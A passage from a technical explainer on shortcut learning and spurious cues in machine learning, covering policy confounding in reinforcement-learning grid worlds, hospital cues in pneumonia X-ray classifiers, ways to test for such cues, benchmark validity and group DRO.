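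The same thing happened in two other small grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It always has the key when it nears the door, so it can ignore whether it has the key, and it fails when an episode starts near the door. Diversion shows that policy confounding does not require a hidden variable, because the observation always includes the agent's row. The agent normally stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row number, and it fails when a barrier forces it into the bottom row.

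#### Keeping the exceptions in the data

DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience (a *replay buffer*), did well in both the original and the changed versions of all three environments. Its buffer still contained episodes from earlier policies, including routes that the agent no longer took. In the icy maze, DQN kept its performance with a buffer of 100,000 steps but got worse with only the latest 10,000, because the agent's recent behaviour dominated the data.

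Exploration can have the same effect as a long memory. DQN with the small buffer did well on ice if it kept choosing random actions 10% of the time. PPO kept its performance there when the researchers replaced 20% of its actions with random ones, but this was not enough in Key2Door. A few random steps in a corridor may seldom bring an agent to the door without the key. Exploration can be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much noise changes which policy is best.

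Each result averages ten runs, but the environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues built them to demonstrate the problem. The experiments don't show how often it occurs in more realistic settings.

### Why few training environments act like missing information

An agent can also lack information because it has practised in too few environments, even when its observations are complete. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. In new zoos, the map is the better choice only if the robot reads more than 95% of them correctly.

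In a similar experiment, an agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right. An agent trained with DQN learned to give the same answer every time it saw a given picture. This is ideal for pictures it has learned, but if its first guess about a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess.

Suppose there are ten labels, the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. The average returns would be:

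| After a wrong first guess | Wrong guesses per misread picture | Average return on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same guess | 20 | −2.00 |
| Guess at random among all ten labels | 8.8 | −0.88 |
| Try the other nine labels in random order | 5 | −0.50 |

All three agents would have a perfect return of zero on pictures they had learned, so training gives no reason to prefer the last one. In the experiment, too, agents that guessed at random or eliminated labels after an error matched the training performance of the agent that repeated itself and did better on new pictures.

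Ghosh and colleagues formalise the missing information as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to the limits of what it knows. Many possible environments fit the same training data. An unfamiliar picture might show a T-shirt in one environment and a coat in another. Each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random according to how plausible it is given the training data, and the agent is not told which one it is in.

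The agent's cell for that picture therefore merges situations that need different answers, even though the picture determines the answer in the real environment. A wrong guess of "T-shirt" splits the cell by ruling out every environment in which that guess would have been right. An agent can use this information only if it remembers its failed guesses instead of responding to the current picture alone.

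This failure involves no change of source, since new pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, and more training pictures would reduce it. To close this estimation gap, the agent needs a more detailed rule that also takes account of its earlier guesses, although a simpler rule usually closes such gaps. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, describes another example, an agent that takes a wrong turn in an unfamiliar maze and can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

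The researchers prove that an agent's expected return in new situations equals its return in the epistemic POMDP. The proof assumes that the real environment is drawn at random from those the designer considered possible, with the probabilities the designer assigned. Even when that assumption holds, the plausibility of each environment is usually too hard to compute, so they propose an approximation called LEEP, which trains several policies on resampled data. LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically.

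### Giving rare cases more weight

Policy confounding gets worse as exceptions become rare, so a training method could be designed to learn more from each one. Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that a standard tool, the *advantage*, already does this. Algorithms such as PPO change the probability of each action they have tried, using a weight that depends on how well the action turned out. That weight can be Q, the expected return after taking the action, or the advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the situations that the agent treats as the same.

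For a state s and action a, Suau proves that

advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q′),

where P is how often that combination of state and action occurs in its cell, and Q′ is the average value of all the other combinations in the cell. Common combinations have a high P and get less weight, while rare ones get more.

In a version of Key2Door, suppose the agent is next to the door and represents only its location, not whether it has the key. Moving right has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages depend on how often the agent takes the best action:

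| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

When Q is the weight, each success makes the agent more likely to move right at this location, but a failure without the key has zero weight, so the agent learns nothing directly from it. When the advantage is the weight, a failure strongly discourages the move, and another routine success has almost no effect.

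In experiments with three grid worlds, agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and changed environments, but agents trained with Q did badly in the changed ones. In the maze with the coloured signals, the agent trained with Q mostly ignored the signal after the start. The one trained with advantages kept using the signal and took varied paths, which would also have made the correlation between location and signal weaker.

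In theory, the choice of weight does not change the average update over unlimited data. It matters in practice because each training batch is finite and may contain only one of the situations that the agent merges. Larger batches accordingly helped agents trained with Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the maze. Sampling noise, which causes narrow overfitting, can therefore also make an agent more likely to learn a shortcut.

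PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau's explanation is that most versions rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes the extra weight on rare cases. Agents generalised better when he turned rescaling off. This fits his explanation, but all the tests used the same three environments, which were designed to show policy confounding. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates Q from the full state, for example by recording actual returns. The extra weight also doesn't help if the rare cases never occur.

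### Training from states the agent would not visit

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, create more exceptions to the correlation by making the agent practise in states that its best policy would avoid. Their simplest example is a cross-shaped grid with a goal at the centre. The agent trains in four versions, each with a different background colour and starting arm. If it always takes the shortest route, each colour goes with exactly one action, so the agent can choose its action by colour alone.

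The agent could also reach the other three arms in each version. Across all 16 combinations of colour and arm, every colour occurs once with each best action, so the correlation vanishes. An agent trained with PPO solved the four training versions perfectly but failed on a white background. An agent that had practised from all the reachable positions generalised to the white background, though it had never seen white either.

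Extra experience can make an agent's value estimates less accurate, as the researchers found in Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal through doorways. They trained a DQN agent on 200 layouts and tested it on others. Adding some random moves to its replay buffer hardly changed performance on the training layouts and slightly improved it on new ones. But it also increased the *value error*, the gap between the agent's estimates of Q and the true optimal values, averaged over all states in the training layouts.

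The error rises because DQN estimates the value of an action partly from its estimate for the next state. If the agent reaches an unusual state by a random move and then makes another random move, it may never see what the best action there leads to. The extra states weaken the old correlation, but their wrong values can introduce new correlations. In Four Rooms, the benefit seems to have slightly outweighed the harm.

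Their method, Explore-Go, is designed for both variety and accuracy. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps of pure exploration. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it ends up, and trains only on this second part. Because it follows its own policy from there, it sees the consequences of the actions it would choose. With Explore-Go, both PPO and DQN did better on new Four Rooms layouts, and DQN also had a lower value error. Another method explored more of the training layouts but had a higher value error and generalised less well.

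The comparisons count the exploration steps, so Explore-Go did not get more experience than the other methods. It also improved results in a first-person 3D maze. However, most of the tasks involve reaching a particular place, and the researchers say their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between variety and accuracy. Exploration can weaken the link between the background and the best action only if it takes the agent to states where that link does not hold.

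### Splitting observations that the agent confuses

When an observation merges situations that need different actions, exploration alone cannot separate them. The agent then needs to refine its rule by splitting cells. An early algorithm, UTree, split observations according to the agent's history where this improved its predictions. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for splits that would lead to better decisions. One of their examples is a computer tutor, which might need a new sensor to tell frustrated students from others with the same test results.

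Their algorithm considers each observation in turn and supposes that it merges two hidden situations. It uses the order of events in past episodes to guess which situation the agent was in each time, then works out the best policy if the agent could tell them apart. The score for a proposed split is

(difference between the old and new policies) × (gain in value) / (uncertainty about the new value).

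The algorithm requires a different policy because an apparent gain could otherwise come merely from better estimates. It divides by uncertainty, which it measures by repeatedly resampling the old data, to guard against splits that look good by chance. If the best score is high enough, the algorithm proposes that split to a human designer, who can add a sensor that makes the distinction.

In a small maze, the algorithm split an observation shared by two places that called for different moves. It found the best policy in fewer episodes than a method that had outperformed UTree. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the algorithm started with two observations and found the best policy after three splits. The agent therefore needed to distinguish far fewer situations than the simulation's 64 states.

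Both experiments used a simulated designer with access to the true states, which a real designer would not have. Keramati and Brunskill also show that, with unlimited data, the algorithm stops splitting once all the states in each cell have the same best action. This analysis assumes that the agent keeps trying every action after every observation, which an agent with a fixed habit does not do. If the agent never leaves the upper path after a green signal, its data contain no sign that the upper path could require the purple goal, so splitting by signal would seem to gain nothing.

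### What an agent's memory must separate

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what an agent must remember to perform well. The agent answers yes-or-no questions about what it would observe after a series of actions. A *history* is everything it has seen and done so far. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the right answer to some question is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each with a probability of at least 1/2 + γ. If the agent's memory merges the histories, the agent must answer "yes" with the same probability x after both. It is then wrong with probability 1 − x after one history and x after the other, so its average error is one half for any x.

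A wrong answer costs the agent at least a share

c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

of the success it could have had. For γ = 0.4, the right answer succeeds at least 90% of the time and the wrong one at most 10%, so the loss is at least 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen pair of histories and question combine in this way, with the memory merging the two histories. Then the average loss, or *regret*, is at least

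q × c/2.

An agent with lower regret must have merged fewer such pairs. The result resembles Wang and colleagues' bound on merged states, but it applies to an agent's memory and also covers agents that choose at random.

Low regret shows that the memory separates these histories, but not how it does so or how to train an agent to do it. The yes-or-no answers also aren't enough to determine the exact probabilities behind them, since an agent should answer "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that bets at many odds can recover those probabilities approximately.

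The theorem's lower bound on regret depends on which histories the test includes. In the maze with the coloured signals, suppose two agents are on the upper path, one that saw green and one that saw purple. Going to the green goal is certain to earn the reward for one of them and certain not to for the other, so γ = 0.5 and c = 1. If a fifth of the test consists of such pairs, an agent that remembers only its location has an average regret of at least 0.1. But if the test includes only episodes in which the agent took its usual path, no agent on the upper path has seen purple. Then q = 0, and an agent that has forgotten the signal can score perfectly.

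## Which held-out tests expose the dependence, and which hide it?

Most classifier test sets have the same weakness as a maze test that covers only the agent's usual path. Researchers usually shuffle their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. If they set aside 200 of the 1,000 scans this way, the tag would match the lesion in about 180 of them, so a rule that used only the tag would score about 90% in both training and testing.

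Cross-validation repeats the split with different examples set aside and averages the results, which gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, points out that the method assumes independent samples from a single distribution and cannot detect when this assumption fails. For example, if a model predicts students' marks, leaving out one student at a time measures how well it does at schools in its training data, while leaving out one school at a time measures how well it does at new schools. But someone has to realise that schools matter before they can split the data by school.

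A larger sample doesn't help either. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible expected error on one distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

The metal token that Bell and Wang discuss comes from a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained a neural network on images from the first two. No patient had images in both the training and test sets, so the network could not succeed by recognising patients it had seen in training.

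On new patients from the same two hospitals, the network had an AUC of 0.931, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it 93.1% of the time. On patients from Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

Of the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai had positive pneumonia labels on 34.2% of its images and the NIH on only 1.2%. Ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC compares pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the joint test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. Nearly all the other pairs come from a single hospital, where this ranking is no better than chance.

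The network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its performance within either training hospital. Most of the drop from the internal score of 0.931 seems to come from inflation of that score rather than special difficulty with Indiana's images. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

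Zech and colleagues got better evidence that the cue did harm by varying its strength. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
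| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the hospital became more predictive of the label, the internal score rose and the external score fell. All five sets had about the same number of pneumonia cases, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the lower external scores. The confidence intervals for the external scores overlap, though, so the internal rise is better established than the external fall.

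Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for over 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The maps that highlight the metal token come from this second network, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token. Identifying the hospital didn't require the token either, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do it with at least 95% confidence. Covering the token would therefore have left most of the cue in place.

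Part of the difference between the hospitals came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sources used a stricter standard, so an image's label depended partly on which hospital it came from.

### Four ways to test for a cue

To test whether a rule depends on the scanner tag, someone can delete the tag from the test images, make it independent of the label, reverse its relation to the label, or collect images elsewhere. Here is how three rules would perform as the tag's relation to the lesion changes. The middle rule is for the case where blur hides the lesion in a fifth of the scans.

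| Test set | Tag matches lesion | Tag only | Lesion where visible, otherwise tag | Lesion only, all scans sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 90% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Tag independent of label | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Tag reversed | 10% | 10% | 82% | 100% |

#### Deleting the cue

Deletion seems the most direct test, but accuracy could drop because the edited image is unfamiliar, since a scan with a blank corner may be unlike anything the network has seen. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports that a model trained only on pictures of people with black hair was less confident on pictures of people with grey hair, even though hair colour carried no information about the label in training. Deletion can also miss a cue that is present elsewhere in the image, as the hospital's signature was in the X-rays.

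A control model helps with the first problem. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five sounds. For applause, they trained one classifier on clips that also contained laughter and a control on clips without it. They tested both classifiers on clips with and without laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. Each score below averages the accuracy on the target sound and the accuracy on all the others.

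| Target and cue | Trained with cue: cue present, then absent | Control: cue present, then absent | Extra drop compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943, 0.868 | 0.801, 0.899 | 0.173 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889, 0.713 | 0.845, 0.762 | 0.093 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897, 0.767 | 0.813, 0.807 | 0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847, 0.579 | 0.829, 0.829 | 0.268 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791, 0.797 | 0.821, 0.856 | 0.029 |

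Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut if its own score dropped significantly without the cue, which happened for every pair except the dog and the clock. They say this comparison isolates the cue's effect, but the clips with and without the cue are different recordings, and one set may be harder. The control had no reason to rely on wind, yet it also did worse on birds without wind, so nearly half of the other model's drop may come from harder clips. With applause, the control scored higher on the clips without laughter, so the other model's raw drop of 0.075 probably understates its reliance on laughter. These figures are rough because each score has a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.08.

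#### Making it independent

The Waterbirds test set makes the background independent of the bird by changing only the proportions of each bird and background combination, so every image still looks much like the training images. Zech and colleagues' scores within a single hospital have a similar effect, because a cue shared by every patient can't help rank them.

This works only for cues that someone has thought to record. Among Mount Sinai patients who had portable scans, 41.1% of inpatients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of emergency patients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. A network could tell the departments apart perfectly, but the researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images. A model tested only at Mount Sinai could still owe some of its score to this cue.

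An average can also make the problem look smaller than it is. The middle rule in the scanner table scores 90% when the tag is independent of the label, but this is the average of 100% on scans where the tag matches the lesion and 80% on scans where it doesn't. For this reason, researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on such tests.

#### Reversing it

A score well below chance on a reversed test is strong evidence that the model relies on the cue, because a model that merely finds the images difficult should score near chance. In another experiment in *Understanding and Testing Generalization*, reversing the link between gender and hair colour also reversed the model's predictions. But a model can rely on a cue and still score well above chance, as in the scanner table, where the score was 82%.

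A reversed test is a poor target for tuning, because a rule that reversed the scanner-tag rule's predictions would score 90% on it, just as the original rule does on the training data.

#### Collecting data elsewhere

New data from another place can expose cues that nobody suspected, but many things change at once. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) finds that shifted test sets contain more images that confuse the model, and that this is a major source of lost accuracy. This finding doesn't fully separate difficulty from reliance on cues, because the measure of confusion comes from the model's own predictions. For example, an image of a ship away from the sea may confuse a model because it learned to use the sea as a cue for ships.

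The result also depends on where the network is tested. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai's images alone, its AUC was 0.802 there, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. Only the drop at the NIH was statistically significant. Testing at more hospitals won't expose a cue that is present at all of them. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well at many hospitals and still miss emergency room patients who have not yet been treated.

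### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

Collecting new data is expensive, and several large comparisons suggest that it may not be needed to choose between models. Models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, even if all of them lost accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The line appears after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. Many researchers took the pattern as evidence that harmful cues are rare in practice.

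In the scanner examples, the rule that is more accurate at the training hospital can be either more or less accurate than the other rule at the test hospital. When the lesion determines the label, the lesion rule beats the tag rule at both hospitals. In the biopsy case, the tag rule is more accurate than the lesion rule at the training hospital but less accurate at the test hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such inverse relations in practice between performance on familiar data (in-distribution, or ID) and on shifted data (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They mainly studied Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds.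 As training length varied, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one tended to move in opposite directions. They also found inverse relations on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds.

With ordinary training, classifiers trained on Camelyon17 differed little in familiar accuracy, and some patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. The patterns became much clearer when Teney and colleagues trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features from one another. The inverse relation between familiar and shifted accuracy disappeared when they plotted only the classifiers with ten passes of training and combined all ten networks in one plot. They think earlier studies missed the relation for this kind of reason. On Waterbirds, the point in training with the highest familiar accuracy was generally not the best point for the shifted data, so stopping there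 would generally have meant choosing the wrong version.

#### When an average hides the reversal

Even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on the shifted test set overall, the relation can be negative for much of that test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several data sets and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for the subset of those examples on which accuracy correlated most negatively with accuracy on familiar data. They measured the correlation again on other models to check that the subset did not merely reflect quirks of the models used to find it.

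The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was below −0.3.

| Data set | Shifted test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
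| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. For the wildlife cameras, it fell from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images. Bobcat pictures in that subset include infrared shots and partly hidden animals, while those left out look more like the training data, with a bobcat in the centre in daylight.

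These drops in correlation don't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. Suppose one model scores 62% on the reversed 77% of a test set and 60% on the rest, while a model with higher familiar accuracy scores 60% and 80%. The second model is better overall, by 64.6% to 61.5%, and only two points worse on the reversed subset. Many models with this pattern would show a strongly negative correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on that subset, even though the better models lose little accuracy there.

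Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the reversals. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and positive on random subsets, similar to the full set. The reversal remained when the researchers chose the subset with one family of networks and checked it with another, although its strength changed.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If a healthy patient is labeled "pneumonia", a better model is more likely to predict "healthy" and be marked wrong. Mislabeling could contribute to the reversal on the X-rays, although it seems unlikely to account for 55,000 of them. Salaudeen and colleagues found that some conditions, such as certain disorders of the lung lining, were more common in the reversed subset than in the full set. They had no such information for most of the other data sets, so the cue, if there is one, remains unknown.

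### Do the benchmarks measure the same thing?

Benchmarks that all measure how well a method prevents reliance on spurious cues should rank methods similarly. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the benchmarks often don't. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image data set. Scores on those two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods.

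Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing for a method to fix.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with those other benchmarks on which the cue causes a similar amount of trouble.

To apply the third condition, they need to measure that trouble. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, then compare how well each predicts the labels of the worst test group:

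K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)].

If K is large, discouraging the use of the cue helps the worst group a lot. If K is near zero, the cue is not the main difficulty. Unlike the mutual information between cue and label, K accounts for how easily a model can learn each feature. Adding noise to the birds in Waterbirds raised K because the background became more useful, while adding noise to the background lowered it.

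K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. Methods that discourage reliance on a cue therefore have little to fix on NICO++, so the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is not very surprising. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds, met none of the three conditions. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third, so improvements there are weaker evidence that a method reduces reliance on cues.

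The third condition depends on how well each benchmark agrees with the others, so it can miss a fault they share. The comparison also includes Citybirds, which the researchers made by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes. This similarity may have helped Waterbirds score well. The researchers recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data.

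### How can researchers find cues they did not suspect?

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automatic way to find candidate cues in text and check whether a classifier uses them. A language model first proposes surface patterns in the training examples without seeing the labels. Each pattern is a small program that returns true or false, for instance by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation. Statistical tests then keep the patterns whose association with a label in one part of the data also appears in another.

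A classifier may not use an association that exists in the data, so two further checks test whether it does. The first checks whether the classifier still predicts the pattern's usual label on examples where that label is wrong. The second is a *counterfactual edit*, in which a language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a cue the classifier uses if the edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

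On MultiNLI, the procedure selected ten patterns and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Both are widely used older language models. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the associated label were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but neither model relied on it.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tried two collections of film reviews, where words such as "terrible" correlate with the label because they express it. The edits confirmed none of the 5 testable patterns in one collection and none of the 8 in the other. This is encouraging evidence that the procedure does not mistake ordinary sentiment words for cues, but it comes from a single run with one model. It also does not show how often the procedure would wrongly report that a model uses some other pattern.

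The error rates of the edits are better known. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. In the other six, the right answer changed, so a classifier should change its prediction too. A 6% rate of such edits could lower the average probability by up to 6 points, twice the threshold for confirming a cue. This could account for some weak effects, but not strong ones. The language model that checks the meaning agreed with the majority of human judges on 80.3% of 1,350 test items, although people often disagree on these items.

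An edited sentence is usually a less unusual input for a model than a scan with a blank corner, but an edit can change more than the pattern. Edits often remove several patterns at once, and the measured effect is then an upper limit for each of them. The method also finds only patterns that a short program can detect, so it misses most differences of topic or style. On CivilComments, it found patterns for six of the eight identity groups in the data but missed "male" and "female".

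Bolaños and colleagues have a related method for sound. It finds the parts of a clip that most affect the classifier's output and uses several audio models to describe them. The descriptions named the cue for three of the four shortcuts that the researchers judged their classifiers had learned. For the fourth, wind, the method produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to check by listening.

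### How to work out why a model fails

When a model performs poorly in use and nobody knows why, a sensible first step is to measure its accuracy on the training data, a same-source held-out set and a cue-removed test. A large estimation gap usually points to narrow overfitting. A large shift gap points to reliance on the cue, provided a control model does not lose as much accuracy on the same test. If all three scores are equally low, the labels may be noisy, the observation may lack a distinction the rule needs, or the model may be too simple to learn the rule. If nobody has suspected the right cue, no test removes it, and the shift gap remains unknown.

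A learning curve can also indicate what more data would do. It plots the three scores at each training set size, such as a quarter, half, and all of the data.

| As training data increase | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation gap closes, cue-removed accuracy rises | Narrow overfitting | The model may be using the cue less because it has seen more exceptions |
| Estimation gap closes, cue-removed accuracy stays low | Reliance on a cue | The test may be harder for other reasons, or the model may still be about to learn the core feature |
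| No estimation gap, same-source accuracy stops rising below the required level | Noisy labels or merged situations | The model may be too simple |

The second row describes the learner that split its cells by serial code. A flat curve can still change later, though, as the networks in Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments eventually learned the core feature.

#### Supplying the missing variable

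If the observation seems to lack a distinction, one can add it and retest. With blurred scans, a radiologist could examine each patient by other means and record whether there is a lesion. A model given this record as an extra input would be right for every new patient at both hospitals. To check that the gain doesn't come just from having more cells, one can replace the record with a meaningless variable that has as many values and compare accuracy on new patients.

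If the added variable makes no difference, it may be irrelevant, it may predict the training labels less well than the cue does (as in the biopsy case), or the model may already have had access to it and relied on the cue instead. To find out whether the model failed to use information it already had, one can train a new model without the added variable, on data in which the cue is independent of the label. If accuracy on the cue-removed test rises, the observation contained useful information that the first model did not use. Accuracy would rise with Waterbirds, but it would stay at 50% with fully blurred scans because those images contain nothing else to learn from.

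This test is inconclusive if the added variable is itself a cue. For example, recording the patient's ward might raise accuracy at every hospital that organises its wards the same way, so the ward variable needs its own cue-removed test.

#### Looking for structure in the errors

Errors within a cell are also informative. The tag rule misclassifies 50 training patients with a portable tag, and none of them has lesions. Random errors would rarely match a patient feature so closely. But a search through hundreds of features is likely to find some pattern by chance, so any pattern found this way needs to be confirmed on new cases.

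Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, warn against treating even a persistent pattern of errors as proof that a model merges different situations. They imagine a classifier with 95% accuracy that keeps failing on one small group. The group's labels may be less reliable, its data may have shifted since training, a variable may be missing, or the model may be merging cases it could have kept apart. They suggest first obtaining verified labels and measuring the missing context. If the errors remain, and then disappear with a richer representation, merging becomes the more likely explanation. In another example, errors increase after someone replaces a sensor, and recalibrating the sensor fixes them without any change to the model. They have not tested their proposed framework on real systems.

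Collecting several independent labels per input can distinguish noise from merging more directly. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, use such labels to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to a more expensive one. They group the inputs for which the cheap model gives the same prediction, then use the labels to estimate how much of the loss in each group is unavoidable noise and how much a better model could remove.

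The cell of patients with a portable tag, of whom 90% need treatment, shows why this works. If every patient in the cell had the same 90% chance of a positive label, two independent labels for one patient would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the cell instead merged patients who certainly need treatment with others who certainly don't, the two labels would always agree. In general, if A is the rate of agreement and p the average chance of a positive label, then

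variance of the chances within the cell = (A − p² − (1 − p)²) / 2.

For the merged cell, this is (1 − 0.82)/2 = 0.09, the same as the squared error that no learner can avoid on the blurred scans. For the cell with pure noise, it is zero.

The calculation fails if the two labels share a mistake, for example because both doctors read the same misleading report. It also can't be done for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovered. With a single label per patient, the noisy cell and the merged cell produce the same data unless someone finds a further variable that splits them. Raynal and colleagues would classify this case as "non-determined" until someone makes an observation for which the two explanations predict different results.

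## Does dividing the training data into groups help when the groups are wrong?

A common remedy for reliance on a cue is to sort the training examples into groups and require the learner to do well on every group. These groups differ from the cells of a partition, which contain situations the learner can't tell apart. A group contains training examples that researchers have given the same tag, and the tag can depend on facts the learner never observes, including the right answer. For example, the Waterbirds dataset has a group for waterbirds on land, but a network classifying a new photograph doesn't receive the photograph's group as input.

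Groups change how the learner is trained to use its observations without adding to them. Suppose researchers sort the blurred scans into four groups by lesion and scanner tag. The learner sees only the tag, so it must give the same prediction to all patients with the same tag, whether or not they have a lesion. Any prediction other than 50% favours one of the two groups with that tag at the expense of the other. A learner that minimises its loss on the worst group will therefore predict 50% for everyone. It no longer relies on the tag, but it does no better than chance at either hospital. With sharp images, the same four groups would push it to rely on the lesion.

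### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in the group where that average is highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g],

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. If a learner gives the tag's usual answer a probability of 90%, its average logarithmic loss on the scanner data is 0.33, but its loss on the exceptions is 2.30. Group DRO tries to reduce the 2.30. In practice, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of whichever groups currently have a high loss.

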